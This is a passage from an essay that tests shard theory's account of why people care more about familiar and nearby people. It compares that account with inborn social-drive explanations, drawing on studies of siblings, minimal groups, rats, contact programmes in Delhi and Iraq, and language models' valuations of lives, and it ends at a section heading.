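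The highlighted group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the island's population. Participants applied the rule to that group alone in 54, 45, 43 and 19 per cent of trials respectively, excluding trials with uninterpretable answers. Partington and colleagues explain this with the size principle, which favours the smallest set that contains all the examples. If a rule covers everyone and the four examples are random, the chance that all four come from a group making up 20 per cent of the population is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 1 in 625. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 625 to 1, compared with only about 2.4 to 1 when the group makes up 80 per cent.

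An ideal learner with no initial preference would almost never apply the rule to the other group in the 20 per cent condition, and would do so 29 per cent of the time in the 80 per cent condition. The adults did so 28 per cent of the time in the first condition and 48 per cent in the second. Partington and colleagues conclude that people lean towards inclusive rules. Five- and six-year-olds leaned further that way. Even when the highlighted group was a small minority, they applied the rule to everyone in 62 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent for seven- and eight-year-olds.

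The adults may not all have had the same lean. If 28 per cent of them always assumed an inclusive rule and the rest had no preference, we would expect figures of 28 and 49 per cent in the two conditions, very close to the actual results. Some people may therefore start with a much wider idea than others of whom a rule covers, but the averages can't establish this.

The size principle also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases the rule covers. The boy in the valley met only speakers of his dialect because nobody else lived there, so he can't infer from the absence of outsiders whether they deserve help. His situation is closest to the condition with one group on the island, in which adults applied the rule to the visiting Zorg about 72 per cent of the time. The situation of the girl in the divided town is closer to the condition with a small highlighted group, since she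 can see people in need whom nobody praises her for helping.

These participants were inferring who may wear a ribbon, though, not learning whom to care about. Partington and colleagues show that people can infer a narrow rule without any bias towards their own group, since the participants belonged to neither group. They don't show that credit assignment follows the same statistics when people learn from a reward such as a smile.

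### Which histories should produce parochial concern

Shard theory supports the prediction that familiarity bias should be strongest in people who grew up among several groups, were rewarded for helping their own, and met indifference or disapproval when they helped the others. The bias should be stronger still if adults named the groups when giving praise. It should be weak in people who were similarly rewarded for helping many kinds of people. In people who only ever met their own kind, it could be strong or weak, depending on their concepts.

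Helping every kind of person face to face should not reduce distance bias, since only rewards from helping people out of sight, like the helpline's callers, would do that. A person who regularly sent money to relatives abroad and received grateful letters might respond strongly to absent relatives and weakly to a stranger at the door.

The prediction also implies that mixing groups is not enough to widen concern. Children from two communities could attend the same school for years without ever being rewarded for helping someone from the other community, so contact experiments provide evidence about shard theory only if researchers know which rewards the contact brought. If people rewarded for helping insiders and outsiders alike turned out to be as biased as people scolded for helping outsiders, something other than differences in reward would have to explain the bias.

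## The rival explanation from inborn social drives

The main alternative to shard theory's explanation is that evolution built parochial concern into people. Ancestors who favoured their relatives and their own group may have left more descendants, who inherited the same leanings. If so, a girl could grow up partial to her own community even if adults had thanked her equally for helping people inside and outside it.

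Pope and Turner object to such explanations on the grounds that "outsider" is a learned concept. They rely on an argument that Turner had published two months earlier in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022).

### Can genes single out an outsider?

Suppose we want to train an AI to value trees, and it will learn a concept of a tree much like ours. Before training begins, we would like to write a program that checks how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner thinks we probably can't, because we don't know in advance which circuits will represent trees, or in what form. He thinks the same obstacle prevents genes from specifying a circuit that activates exactly when someone thinks about death, their family or a person of higher status. Specifying a circuit for thoughts about outsiders would be no easier.

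Genes can connect circuits to the senses, because nerve cells from the eye reach the brain at predictable places. Turner therefore has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces. He thinks an inborn bias has to start from something a person can see, hear, smell or feel. An unfamiliar accent might qualify, but being a citizen of a hostile country would not.

Turner doubts that genes could rely on a concept being in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, because the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. He put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after talking to Ngo, and then lowered it to 3. He lowered it partly because he read that chicks' pecking, which had seemed purely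 instinctive, develops from movements they make inside the egg.

Critics suggested ways around the obstacle. One proposed that genes could store a few compressed examples of a tree and that, once the brain has formed, a connection could be made to whichever cell responds to them most. Another pointed out that the cortex evolved on top of older circuits that control fear and hunger. Thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon changes the state of the body, and the cortex learns to predict such changes, so the thought becomes tied to the older circuits, which genes did build. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these circuits more, but asked for evidence that genes access abstract concepts through them.

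Under both suggestions, genes only have to supply a signal and some means of learning which concepts go with it, so they don't have to encode where a concept will be.

### How another person's welfare could become rewarding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who taught himself neuroscience, has developed a detailed version of this idea. He agrees with much of shard theory, including that reward strengthens whatever thoughts came just before it, and Pope and Turner took their assumption about the near-random cortex from him. But he thinks the inborn circuits include a good deal of social machinery, which he describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

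The rival explanation starts with brainstem detectors that respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They all switch on one signal, which Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species).

A learning circuit then extends the signal to people who are absent. Byrnes explains this with spiders. The brainstem detects a skittering shape and triggers an alarm, and the learning circuit learns to predict that alarm from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. It comes to predict alarm from the word "spider", or from hearing that there is one behind you, and the prediction itself can trigger the alarm. In the same way, thinking about an absent friend can trigger the signal that normally requires a face or a voice. This avoids the problem in Turner's argument, because the learning circuit finds the concept through what the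 cortex is representing when the detector is active.

The brain must also work out what the other person feels. Byrnes proposes that when the person-signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second, so the cortex associates any feeling it represents at that moment with the other person. If that feeling is distress, a circuit that learned to recognise the brain's own distress responds to it too, and because the person-signal is on, the inborn circuits can treat the distress as someone else's. In his example, talking to a tyrannical boss called Zoe is often stressful, but this circuit responds only when Zoe herself seems stressed.

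Two further settings determine what the other person's feeling does to us. One runs from friend to enemy. The other is arousal, a brief jolt of alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake with this person. Byrnes gives diagrams and no equation, but we can approximate his proposal as

reward = arousal × friendship × how the other person seems to feel,

where friendship is negative for enemies and the last term is negative for suffering. Suppose a neighbour, a boss and a rival all suffer equally, at −1. With friendship of 0.8 and arousal of 0.3, the neighbour's suffering produces a reward of −0.24, which is mildly unpleasant. The boss is just as much a friend, but with arousal of 0.9 the figure is −0.72. For a rival with friendship of −0.8 and the same high arousal it is +0.72, so the rival's suffering is as pleasant as the boss's is unpleasant.

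Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learning circuit, and fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He considers the rest speculative and oversimplified at best.

### What switches sympathy off

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the pleasure we get when people we like or look up to seem happy, and the displeasure when they seem to suffer, "Sympathy Reward". It can fail if we aren't thinking about the person or wrongly believe they are doing well. It can also fail when we look straight at someone but the signal that marks them as a person doesn't come on, for instance because we attend to a deformity instead of the face, or think of them as a kind of machine. Sympathy is weaker if the person seems unimportant, and it reverses if they seem like an enemy.

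This account covers both biases that shard theory was meant to explain. A child in front of us activates the face and voice detectors directly, whereas a distant child can activate the person-signal only through learned predictions. Byrnes describes a news article about an earthquake across the world as several steps removed from the original signals. Familiarity bias can arise even between two people in the same room, if one of them seems unimportant, hostile or not quite a person.

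He also describes a motive for caring less. A sympathetic person finds someone else's suffering unpleasant, and can end the unpleasantness either by helping or by ceasing to feel it. A man who passes the same beggar every morning may start crossing the street, or decide that the beggar is a fraud. Byrnes is more puzzled by why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion, that anxiety holds their attention, and that love and other drives play a part. Shard theory attributes the neglect of distant children to a weak response. Byrnes adds a second explanation, that some people would feel a great deal if they let themselves, but avoid doing so.

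This explanation is weakest on how the brain decides who is a friend. Byrnes suggests that we come to see people as friends when good things happen around them, such as being fed when we are hungry, and that we extend this to people who resemble them. He thinks other inborn circuits contribute, but admits he is hazy about the details. As far as he explains it, familiarity bias depends on whom a person has had good experiences with and which features count as resemblance. Pope and Turner's account has the same gap.

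The friend-or-enemy setting is also flexible. When a reader asked why people feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier, Byrnes answered that the setting can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspects of the person we focus on. That may well be true, but it lets the account fit both cruelty and kindness towards enemies. Byrnes doubts psychology experiments could settle such questions, because he expects he could easily explain either result. Shard theory's critics made a similar complaint about its imagined histories of reward.

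### Would empathy arise anyway?

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, thinks that empathy needs no special machinery. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that the brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns to estimate rewards by comparing new situations with old ones. A good world model represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because both involve pain. The brain therefore estimates similar rewards for both, and her pain seems bad too. Millidge adds that evolution often narrows this empathy, for example to exclude rivals and members of other groups, so on his view inborn machinery is needed to explain only the limits of concern.

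Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu with feta. They look similar and we can pick up both with a fork, but once we have tasted both, liking tofu doesn't make us like feta. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also easy to tell apart, and only eating it is filling. A brain that keeps learning from reward will soon stop assigning value to the friend's meal. Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly feel good about someone else's hug, but he thinks the mistake would not last.

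A reader suggested that the spillover might last in a very social species, because a child who depends on others does better when they do well. Byrnes answered that people drop other childhood habits when their situation changes. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but started without hesitation once he was old enough. If his concern for his parents had come only from needing them, it should have faded once he could support himself.

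His argument doesn't directly refute Pope and Turner, because they don't rely on spillover. A child's smile does reward the adult, and that reward can sustain the adult's concern. But the argument does raise a problem about people who never smile back. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, we would soon learn to feel better by closing our eyes. Likewise, if only visible smiles were rewarding, he would expect concern for absent people to fade as we learned that thinking about them brought no reward. He therefore thinks that believing a friend is happy or suffering must itself produce reward or displeasure, however far away the friend is.

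Shard theorists could reply that learning is less thorough than this. Even if an occasional thought about a distant child brings no reward, it may not trigger enough learning to weaken the child-shard. The disagreement is partly about how quickly unrewarded tendencies fade, and neither Byrnes nor Pope and Turner give a rate.

### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected to shard theory on different grounds in *The heritability of human values* (2022). Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, from 0 to 1. Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, that found an average heritability of 0.49. He reports that political values are about 40 per cent heritable and that studies have found heritable differences in moral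 intuitions and in willingness to help others. He asks why genetic differences predict so much of what people value if genes supply only a few simple rewards and people learn the rest.

Turner had already answered a similar objection. Mathematical ability is heritable too, he said, but presumably nobody is born with circuits for algebra. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how their cells are first connected. The same could be true of values. For example, children who inherit a stronger response to smiles might learn more from each encounter and grow up more helpful.

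Turner's reply works because heritability measures differences between people, not how a trait develops. If everyone had an identical inborn dislike of outsiders, genetic differences would explain none of the variation in it. A value's heritability, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether genes specify it directly.

Miller also reports that growing up in the same home usually makes people little more alike than their genes alone would, which is harder for shard theory to explain. If parents' praise and scolding shape concern, siblings who hear the same praise and scolding should come to resemble each other in whom they care about. The finding therefore counts against the prediction that familiarity bias comes mainly from being rewarded at home for helping one's own kind. Shard theorists could reply that siblings have different friends and that parents treat them differently. Twin studies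 also usually compare families within one society, so they could miss a difference between people raised in a divided town and people raised in a valley where everyone speaks the same dialect.

Miller also thought the argument about inaccessible concepts proved too much. Genes build spines and retinas without access to a finished one, so he saw no reason why they couldn't build a fear of death. Turner replied that he denied only that genes can specify a detector for an abstract thought. He added that evolution "absolutely can and did" favour genes that tend to produce minds that care more about the ingroup. Given this concession, his argument limits how an evolved group bias could work but doesn't count against there being one.

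### Brothers and sisters

Research on siblings gives the two accounts something more specific to explain. In *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked people how many favours they did for a brother or sister and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. They compared the answers with two facts about the person's childhood that would have been reliable signs of kinship for our ancestors: how many years the siblings had lived together, and whether the person had seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn. Older siblings usually had seen this, while younger ones could not have.

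Both signs predicted altruism. It was high among people who had seen the sibling as a newborn, however long they had lived together. Among the others, it was higher in those who had lived with the sibling longer.

Shard theory easily explains the effect of living together, since more years bring more shared games, smiles and thanks. It less easily explains the results for older siblings, who should also become more altruistic with extra years. Perhaps parents praise the older child so much for being gentle with the baby that the shard soon reaches full strength. Researchers could test this by checking whether older children who received little such praise are less altruistic as adults.

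Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides also found that the same two signs predicted how disgusted people were by the idea of sex with the sibling. An inborn system for estimating kinship could produce both altruism and sexual aversion, whereas years of pleasant company wouldn't obviously produce disgust. I think this is the best evidence in this comparison for specific inborn mechanisms. It doesn't particularly favour Byrnes's sympathy circuit, which contains no estimate of kinship, although he expects many other social circuits to exist.

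The finding would also conflict with Turner's argument if an inborn system had to recognise "my mother caring for my brother", because that description is full of learned concepts. But the system might use a rougher sign, such as a baby held close to the most familiar adult. One of Turner's critics compared this sort of process to imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick follows whatever large moving thing is nearby, normally its parent. Turner doesn't count imprinting against his view, because it relies on things the chick can sense. If sensory cues can also lead to lasting concern for a brother, however, genes can attach a bias to a learned concept without locating it.

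These findings come from questionnaires, and older siblings differ from younger ones in many ways besides what they saw. The findings also concern family, whereas outsiders need not have any single childhood sign in common.

### Groups without a past

In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971) randomly assigned schoolboys to new groups. They told some boys that the groups were based on whether they had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen, and others that the groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. The boys tended to give more to members of their own group.

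These results seem to favour an inborn readiness to take sides, but they don't rule out learning from the boys' earlier experience with other groups. Nobody had ever rewarded the boys for helping people who overestimate dots, but a shard can respond to an abstract label such as "my group", which was already familiar to them. They had presumably played in teams and earned cheers for helping their own side. Tajfel and colleagues themselves suggested a learned cause, a general norm about how to treat other groups that is widespread in some societies.

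More surprisingly, the boys often tried to increase their own group's lead, even when their group got less as a result. Suppose a boy can give 10 points to someone in his group and 5 to someone in the other, or 12 and 15. If he cares even slightly about the other group's member, he should choose 12 and 15, because both recipients get more. The child-shard explanation accounts only for weaker concern for outsiders, which can't make him choose 10 and 5. To choose that, he must dislike the other boy's gain or want his own group to win.

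In Byrnes's account, the friend-or-enemy setting could turn negative and make the other boy's gain unpleasant. But the other boy had done nothing to become an enemy, so Byrnes would need to add a circuit that treats a rival group as hostile from the start. Shard theorists would need to add a separate shard for winning, which is easy to imagine in boys who play team games, where the lead decides the result. Repeating the experiment with children who had rarely competed in teams would help decide between these explanations. If they also gave up points to widen the gap, an inborn readiness to treat rival groups as hostile would look more likely.

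### Where the accounts merge

Neither account needs to explain everything about parochial concern. Inborn signals may determine what is rewarding, while learning may determine whom the resulting concern reaches. In the sibling study, people seem to have an inborn response to living with someone in childhood, but their upbringing determines which child they live with. Byrnes's person-detectors are also inborn, but each brain has to learn which thoughts should activate them, and it learns largely from experience which people count as friends. A commenter on Miller's essay guessed that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

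Pope and Turner could accept most of this, since their smile detector is also an inborn social signal. They would have to accept more such signals than they proposed and give up the idea that evolved group bias is implausible in general.

A disagreement remains about whether another person's welfare can be rewarding to someone who sees and hears no sign of it. For example, a donor might give money anonymously every month and never learn what becomes of it. If Byrnes is right, the donor's belief that the money helps is itself rewarding and can sustain the habit. If reward comes only from smiles, thanks and similar signs, the habit should weaken unless something else supports it. Researchers could test this by following such donors for several years, but they would have to rule out the pleasure of imagining other people's approval, which Byrnes thinks people can feel even when they believe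 that nobody will find out.

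## What studies of people and animals show about familiarity and helping

If people learn whom to care about, spending time with an unfamiliar kind of person should change their familiarity bias. How far the change spreads matters too. A pupil who grows fond of one poor classmate may treat only that classmate better, or she may also become kinder to poor children she has never met. Researchers have looked for such changes in rats, schoolchildren, footballers and people in brain scanners. They did not set out to test shard theory or record which acts of helping had earned their subjects a reward, so their results bear on the theory only indirectly.

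### Trapped rats

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues put a male rat in an arena with another male shut in a clear tube, whose door was designed to open only from the outside. If the free rat hadn't opened the door after 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway, and the two rats spent the rest of the hour together. Sessions ran daily for 12 days. A rat counted as an "opener" if it opened the door on two consecutive days and at least three times in total.

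The free rats were all from the white Sprague-Dawley strain. The trapped rat was from either that strain or the black and white Long-Evans strain.

| Free rat's earlier company | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain | Cagemate, own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Own strain | Stranger, own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Own strain | Stranger, other strain | 4 of 16 |
| One rat of the other strain | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
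| One rat of the other strain | Stranger, other strain | 8 of 12 |
| Raised from birth with the other strain | Stranger, other strain | 5 of 8 |
| Raised from birth with the other strain | Stranger, own strain | 1 of 8 |

Shard theory left open whether an agent that had met only its own kind, like the boy in the valley, would care narrowly or widely. These rats helped narrowly, but two weeks with a single Long-Evans companion were enough to change that. Even after returning to their own strain for a week or more, most of these rats freed Long-Evans rats they had never met. They must have learned something about how that strain looks, smells or sounds, not only about their companion.

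The results from the fostered rats are evidence against an inborn preference for one's own strain. These rats grew up in Long-Evans litters and had almost no contact with other Sprague-Dawley rats. Of the eight tested with their own strain, seven did not become openers. The eighth was the only one that had been with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes opened.

However, this part of the evidence is thin. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report that a gap as large as the one between the two fostered groups would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 12 per cent. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others and slower to start opening doors. Without a group fostered by mothers of their own strain, we can't tell whether fostering itself caused this.

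Meeting the other strain was not enough to make rats help it. Because the experimenter always opened the door eventually, even the unhelpful pairs spent at least 20 minutes a day together, or four hours over the whole experiment. Rats with no earlier experience of the strain often spent some of that time fighting. By contrast, when a rat had previously shared a cage with a Long-Evans rat, most pairs were asleep in a huddle within an hour of meeting.

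Nothing suggests that these companions had ever been rewarded for rescuing each other. The experiment fits two explanations. A shard theorist could say that warmth and company led the rat to form a shard around its companion, and that this shard later made the rat more likely to open the door. Byrnes could say that the companion became a friend because good things happened around it, and that the friendship extended to rats that resembled it.

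Researchers also dispute whether rats open the door in order to help. Opening it ends another rat's distress but also brings company, so the results might show only whose company a rat enjoys. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think their earlier work ruled this out. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, describe the question as still open. Their rats opened the door more often and sooner for a trapped cagemate than for an empty tube, which we would expect whether rats want to help or want company.

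### Receiving help from an outsider

People's brains usually respond less to the suffering of outsiders than to that of their own group. *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (Hein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2016) tested whether receiving help from an outsider would strengthen the response to outsiders' suffering. Some participants were helped by a member of another group and others by a member of their own, and the helpers gave something up to help them. Help from an outsider did strengthen the response, and Hein said in a University of Zurich news release that the effect transferred to other members of the helper's group.

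The researchers explain the change by prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between what happens and what the person expected. In the simplest model of this kind,

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being helped counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and a participant starts with an expectation of 0.2 for an outsider and 0.8 for an insider. The outsider's first helpful act produces a prediction error of 0.8 and raises the expectation to 0.6. The second raises it to 0.8 and the third to 0.9. An insider's first helpful act raises the expectation only from 0.8 to 0.9. Help from an outsider therefore changes the participant's expectation more, and most of the change happens early. This agrees with Hein and colleagues' finding that an outsider's help produced a prediction-error signal in the brain,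 and that the signals from the first two helpful acts drove the later change in empathy.

So a learning model fits the change well, but the learning isn't quite what Pope and Turner describe. In their account, the person who helps is rewarded, whereas these participants received help from an outsider and afterwards responded more strongly to outsiders' suffering. That is much closer to Byrnes's idea of how we come to see people as friends. A useful experiment would compare participants who are thanked for helping an outsider with participants who receive an equally pleasant favour from one. Pope and Turner's account implies that the first group should become more helpful.

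Brain imaging also measures responses to other people rather than help given to them. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, a brain region called the anterior insula responds both to our own pain and to the sight of other people's. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* describes an earlier experiment by Hein with members of rival sports teams, in which a stronger insula response went along with greater willingness to share a fellow member's pain, so the measure has some connection with behaviour. But when *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* pooled results from many brain-imaging studies, the extra response to ingroup members in empathy tasks peaked in the medial prefrontal cortex, not the insula.

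People's empathy can change without contact. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, participants watched other people react to someone's pain with high or low empathy, and their own empathy ratings moved in the same direction. A learning model closely predicted the change. Such imitation could explain how people come to care, or stop caring, about groups they have never met.

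### Classmates in Delhi and teammates in Iraq

In 2007, the government of Delhi began requiring most of the city's elite private schools to reserve a fifth of their places for poor children. The rule applied only to new pupils, so for some years only the younger classes in a school included poor pupils. A few schools were exempt or complied a year late. Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, used these differences to estimate how poor classmates affected the behaviour of more than 2,300 rich pupils in 17 schools. Ten of the schools also formed study groups by the alphabetical order of first names, so chance largely determined whether a rich pupil worked with a poor one.

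*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with Christian amateur footballers who had fled the Islamic State. Many Christians suspected their Muslim neighbours of having helped the Islamic State. For a two-month league, some teams received three extra Muslim players, who had also fled the Islamic State, and others received three extra Christians. The sample ranged from 183 to 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome measured.

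| Study | Behaviour | Change with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Rao | Share of 10 rupees given to an unknown poor pupil at another school | From 27 to 39 per cent |
| Rao | Share given to an unknown rich pupil at another school | From 22 to 27 per cent |
| Rao | Payment wanted for a two-hour play date with poor children | From 37 to 30 rupees |
| Mousa | Voting to give a prize to a Muslim on another team | Up 26 points |
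| Mousa | Willingness to join a mixed team next season | Up 13 points |
| Mousa | Training with Muslims six months later | Up 49 points |
| Mousa | Attending a dinner for Christians and Muslims | No detectable change |
| Mousa | Using a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable change |
| Mousa | Giving a dollar to a neutral charity, not a Christian one | No detectable change |

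The effects in Delhi extended to children the pupils had never met. In the giving game, pupils saw only a photograph of the recipient's school, so the recipient was absent as well as unknown. The three-cue illustration can explain part of this result. If contact moves weight from familiar kind to known need, the child-shard's activation for an absent, unfamiliar person in need rises from 0.2 to 0.45. But a rich recipient is of a familiar kind and not in need, so the same change would lower the activation from 0.3 to 0.05, yet the pupils gave rich strangers about a quarter more.

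They seem to have learned something more general about sharing. Many more of them split the money equally. In another game, the proportion who chose five each for themselves and a schoolmate, rather than six for themselves and one for the schoolmate, rose from 54 to about 62 per cent. They weren't copying their poor classmates, who gave away less than they did. Personal contact seems to have mattered a good deal, because when Rao separated the effects of sharing a study group and sharing a classroom, the whole increase in giving to rich strangers was associated with having a poor study partner.

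Having poor classmates made pupils more generous to both rich and poor children, but more sociable only towards poor children. They asked for less money than other pupils to spend two hours on a play date with poor children they didn't know. In a smaller follow-up, they were no keener than other pupils to play with rich children they didn't know.

Rao also ran an experiment at a sports meet between two of the private schools. Pupils watched pairs of runners sprint and chose one from each pair as a possible relay partner. They would then have to spend two hours with their partner. The faster runner was usually poor and the slower one rich. When the prize was 50 rupees, pupils without poor classmates chose the slower rich runner 38 per cent of the time, and pupils with poor classmates did so 19 per cent of the time. When the prize was 500 rupees, both groups did so between 6 and 7 per cent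 of the time, so offering only the large prize would have hidden the effect of having poor classmates. The size of the average effect is uncertain, because the paper gives 12 percentage points in its text but nearly 16 in its table of estimates, and the data come from only two schools.

In Iraq, goodwill towards Muslim teammates extended to other Muslims in the league, and 15 per cent of the mixed teams later recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood. Mousa found little change away from football. Players with Muslim teammates were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslims no less for what Christians had suffered, although they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

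Players may have come to care more about Muslims and still not gone to the restaurant, which was 40 minutes away by car in a city that the Islamic State had captured. The 500-rupee prize in Delhi hid a difference in much the same way. But the players gave away the same dollar whichever charity they chose, so cost can't explain why their donations stayed the same. Loyalty to a church might explain it, since someone can prefer his own church without caring any less about Muslims.

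Among mixed teams that reached the final, players did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers. In shard theory's terms, winning together may have been a stronger reward that built a stronger shard. But Mousa couldn't randomly assign teams to win, and getting on well from the start may have helped some teams win more matches.

Concern spread further in Delhi, but the two studies can't show that the variety of shared activities was the reason, because they differ in several ways at once. The pupils had spent several years doing maths, reading and craft projects with their classmates, while the footballers had spent two months playing one sport. If varied rewards widen a shard, we would expect the classroom to have the wider effect. But the pupils also came from a secure and wealthy group, while the footballers were mostly trying to rebuild their lives after a war. Mousa suggests that war and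 the Christians' position as a threatened minority made it harder for goodwill to spread.

### Children who begin with a wide circle

Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, review evidence that children's moral concern sometimes narrows as they grow older, rather than gradually extending from a few familiar people to others.

In one reviewed study, children aged five to ten heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry, and about a bystander who was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. Younger children in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda generally thought that all three had to help. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents did. Older children in India and Japan mostly still thought that all three did, and those in Uganda were even more likely than younger children to say that friends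 and strangers had to help.

Children and adults differed more when the choice involved animals. In an American study, children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs rather than one person, while adults saved one person even over a hundred dogs.

At least for judgements of obligation, these findings don't fit the idea that concern starts narrow and widens. The evidence on what children do is less clear. Some studies find that older children give more stickers to strangers than younger ones do, while others find that children become choosier with age about whom they help. Marshall and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about behaviour. They also point out that even the youngest children often slightly favour people close to them.

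The findings fit poorly with the simplest version of shard theory, in which a child's concern stays close to the few people around whom it formed, and equally poorly with the idea that evolution makes children favour relatives from the start. A more flexible shard theorist could reply that "help people who are hurt" is an easy rule for a small child to learn, and that the exceptions come later. The five- and six-year-olds in Partington and colleagues' island experiment also leaned towards rules that covered everyone. Marshall and colleagues suggest that adults give young children simple, inclusive messages about helping, and that older children learn about the costs of helping and, in some countries, about individualism. Given the differences between countries, children probably learn at least some of this narrowing of concern.

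Marshall and colleagues also describe a study in which American children and adults judged whether a bystander had to help someone nearby or far away. Younger children were more likely than older children and adults to say yes, however far away the person was. This seems to contradict Pope and Turner's account of distance bias, but it is a weak test because the people in need were characters in a story, as in Göbbels and Hinkel's survey about kidney disease, so none of them was actually present.

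Rats may show a similar narrowing. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, describes one experiment in which adult rats freed only members of their own group, while adolescents also freed outsiders. This single experiment suggests that rats raised only with their own strain may not be selective at every age.

### Which explanation the results favour

The football study is the best evidence for context-bound learning. The players became friendlier to Muslims on the pitch, including some on other teams, but their behaviour showed no detectable change at the dinner table or in Mosul. If they had simply come to see Muslims as mattering as much as Christians, we would expect some of that friendliness to appear elsewhere. The play dates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since contact with poor children made pupils keener to spend time with poor children but not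 with strangers in general.

The extra generosity to rich strangers in Delhi and the judgements of young children both better fit a general concept of persons or of fairness. Shard theory allows for such concepts, because a shard can respond to any concept the agent has, but it didn't predict that a study partner from a poor family would make pupils more generous to the rich.

Almost any account would predict that people and animals become more willing to deal with those they have had good experiences with. The findings that rats free a cagemate and that footballers keep training with their teammates therefore do little to distinguish between the accounts. The same is true of most research on contact between groups. Rao cites an analysis of 27 randomised studies that found an average reduction in prejudice of 0.39 standard deviations. This is a substantial effect, but shard theory, Byrnes's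 account and older psychological theories would all predict some reduction. The brain-imaging experiment is slightly more informative, because receiving help is closer to Byrnes's explanation than to Pope and Turner's. The results from the fostered rats rule out at most a fixed preference for one's own strain, which Byrnes's account doesn't need.

These experiments all concern familiarity much more than distance. Every trapped rat was in the same arena as its potential rescuer, and every recipient in the Delhi giving games was anonymous and out of sight. To test what Pope and Turner say about the drowning child, researchers would have to change only whether the helper can see the person, keeping the kind of person and the need the same.

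## Whether language models weigh some beneficiaries above others

Pope and Turner meant shard theory to cover artificial networks as well as people. Networks are easier to study in some ways, because researchers can ask one the same question thousands of times, and its developers could in principle look up every reward it received. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Its developers then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly.

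These stages roughly match shard theory's predictive learning and reinforcement. But the baby's predictive learning gave it only a picture of the world, while a language model that can predict what people write can already answer as people would, including about whose life matters more, before it receives any reward.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

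To turn these choices into a scale, they assumed that the utility of an outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it, varies at random around an average. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Suppose a model chooses saving people in Japan over saving the same number in the United States nine times out of ten when Japan comes first, and seven times out of ten when it comes second. Overall it chooses Japan 80 per cent of the time. If the two variances add up to 1, the average utilities must differ by about 0.84. A model that always answers "A" would choose each country half the time, which gives a difference of zero.

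The larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. The largest models' preferences were circular (x over y, y over z and z over x) in under 1 per cent of the sampled triples.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved in each country and fitted a curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that the model treats as equal to one Japanese life is e raised to the power (b for Japan − b for the United States) / a. For GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, the answer was roughly ten. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

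These weights are unequal, but they don't seem to reflect a bias towards the familiar. An American company built GPT-4o and trained it on a great deal of American writing, so such a bias would probably put American lives near the top.

The curve is logarithmic, as Pope and Turner suggested it is for people. They attributed that shape to a history of helping one person at a time. GPT-4o may have no such history. If so, either something else can produce the curve or the model learned it from human writing.

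### How much depends on the question

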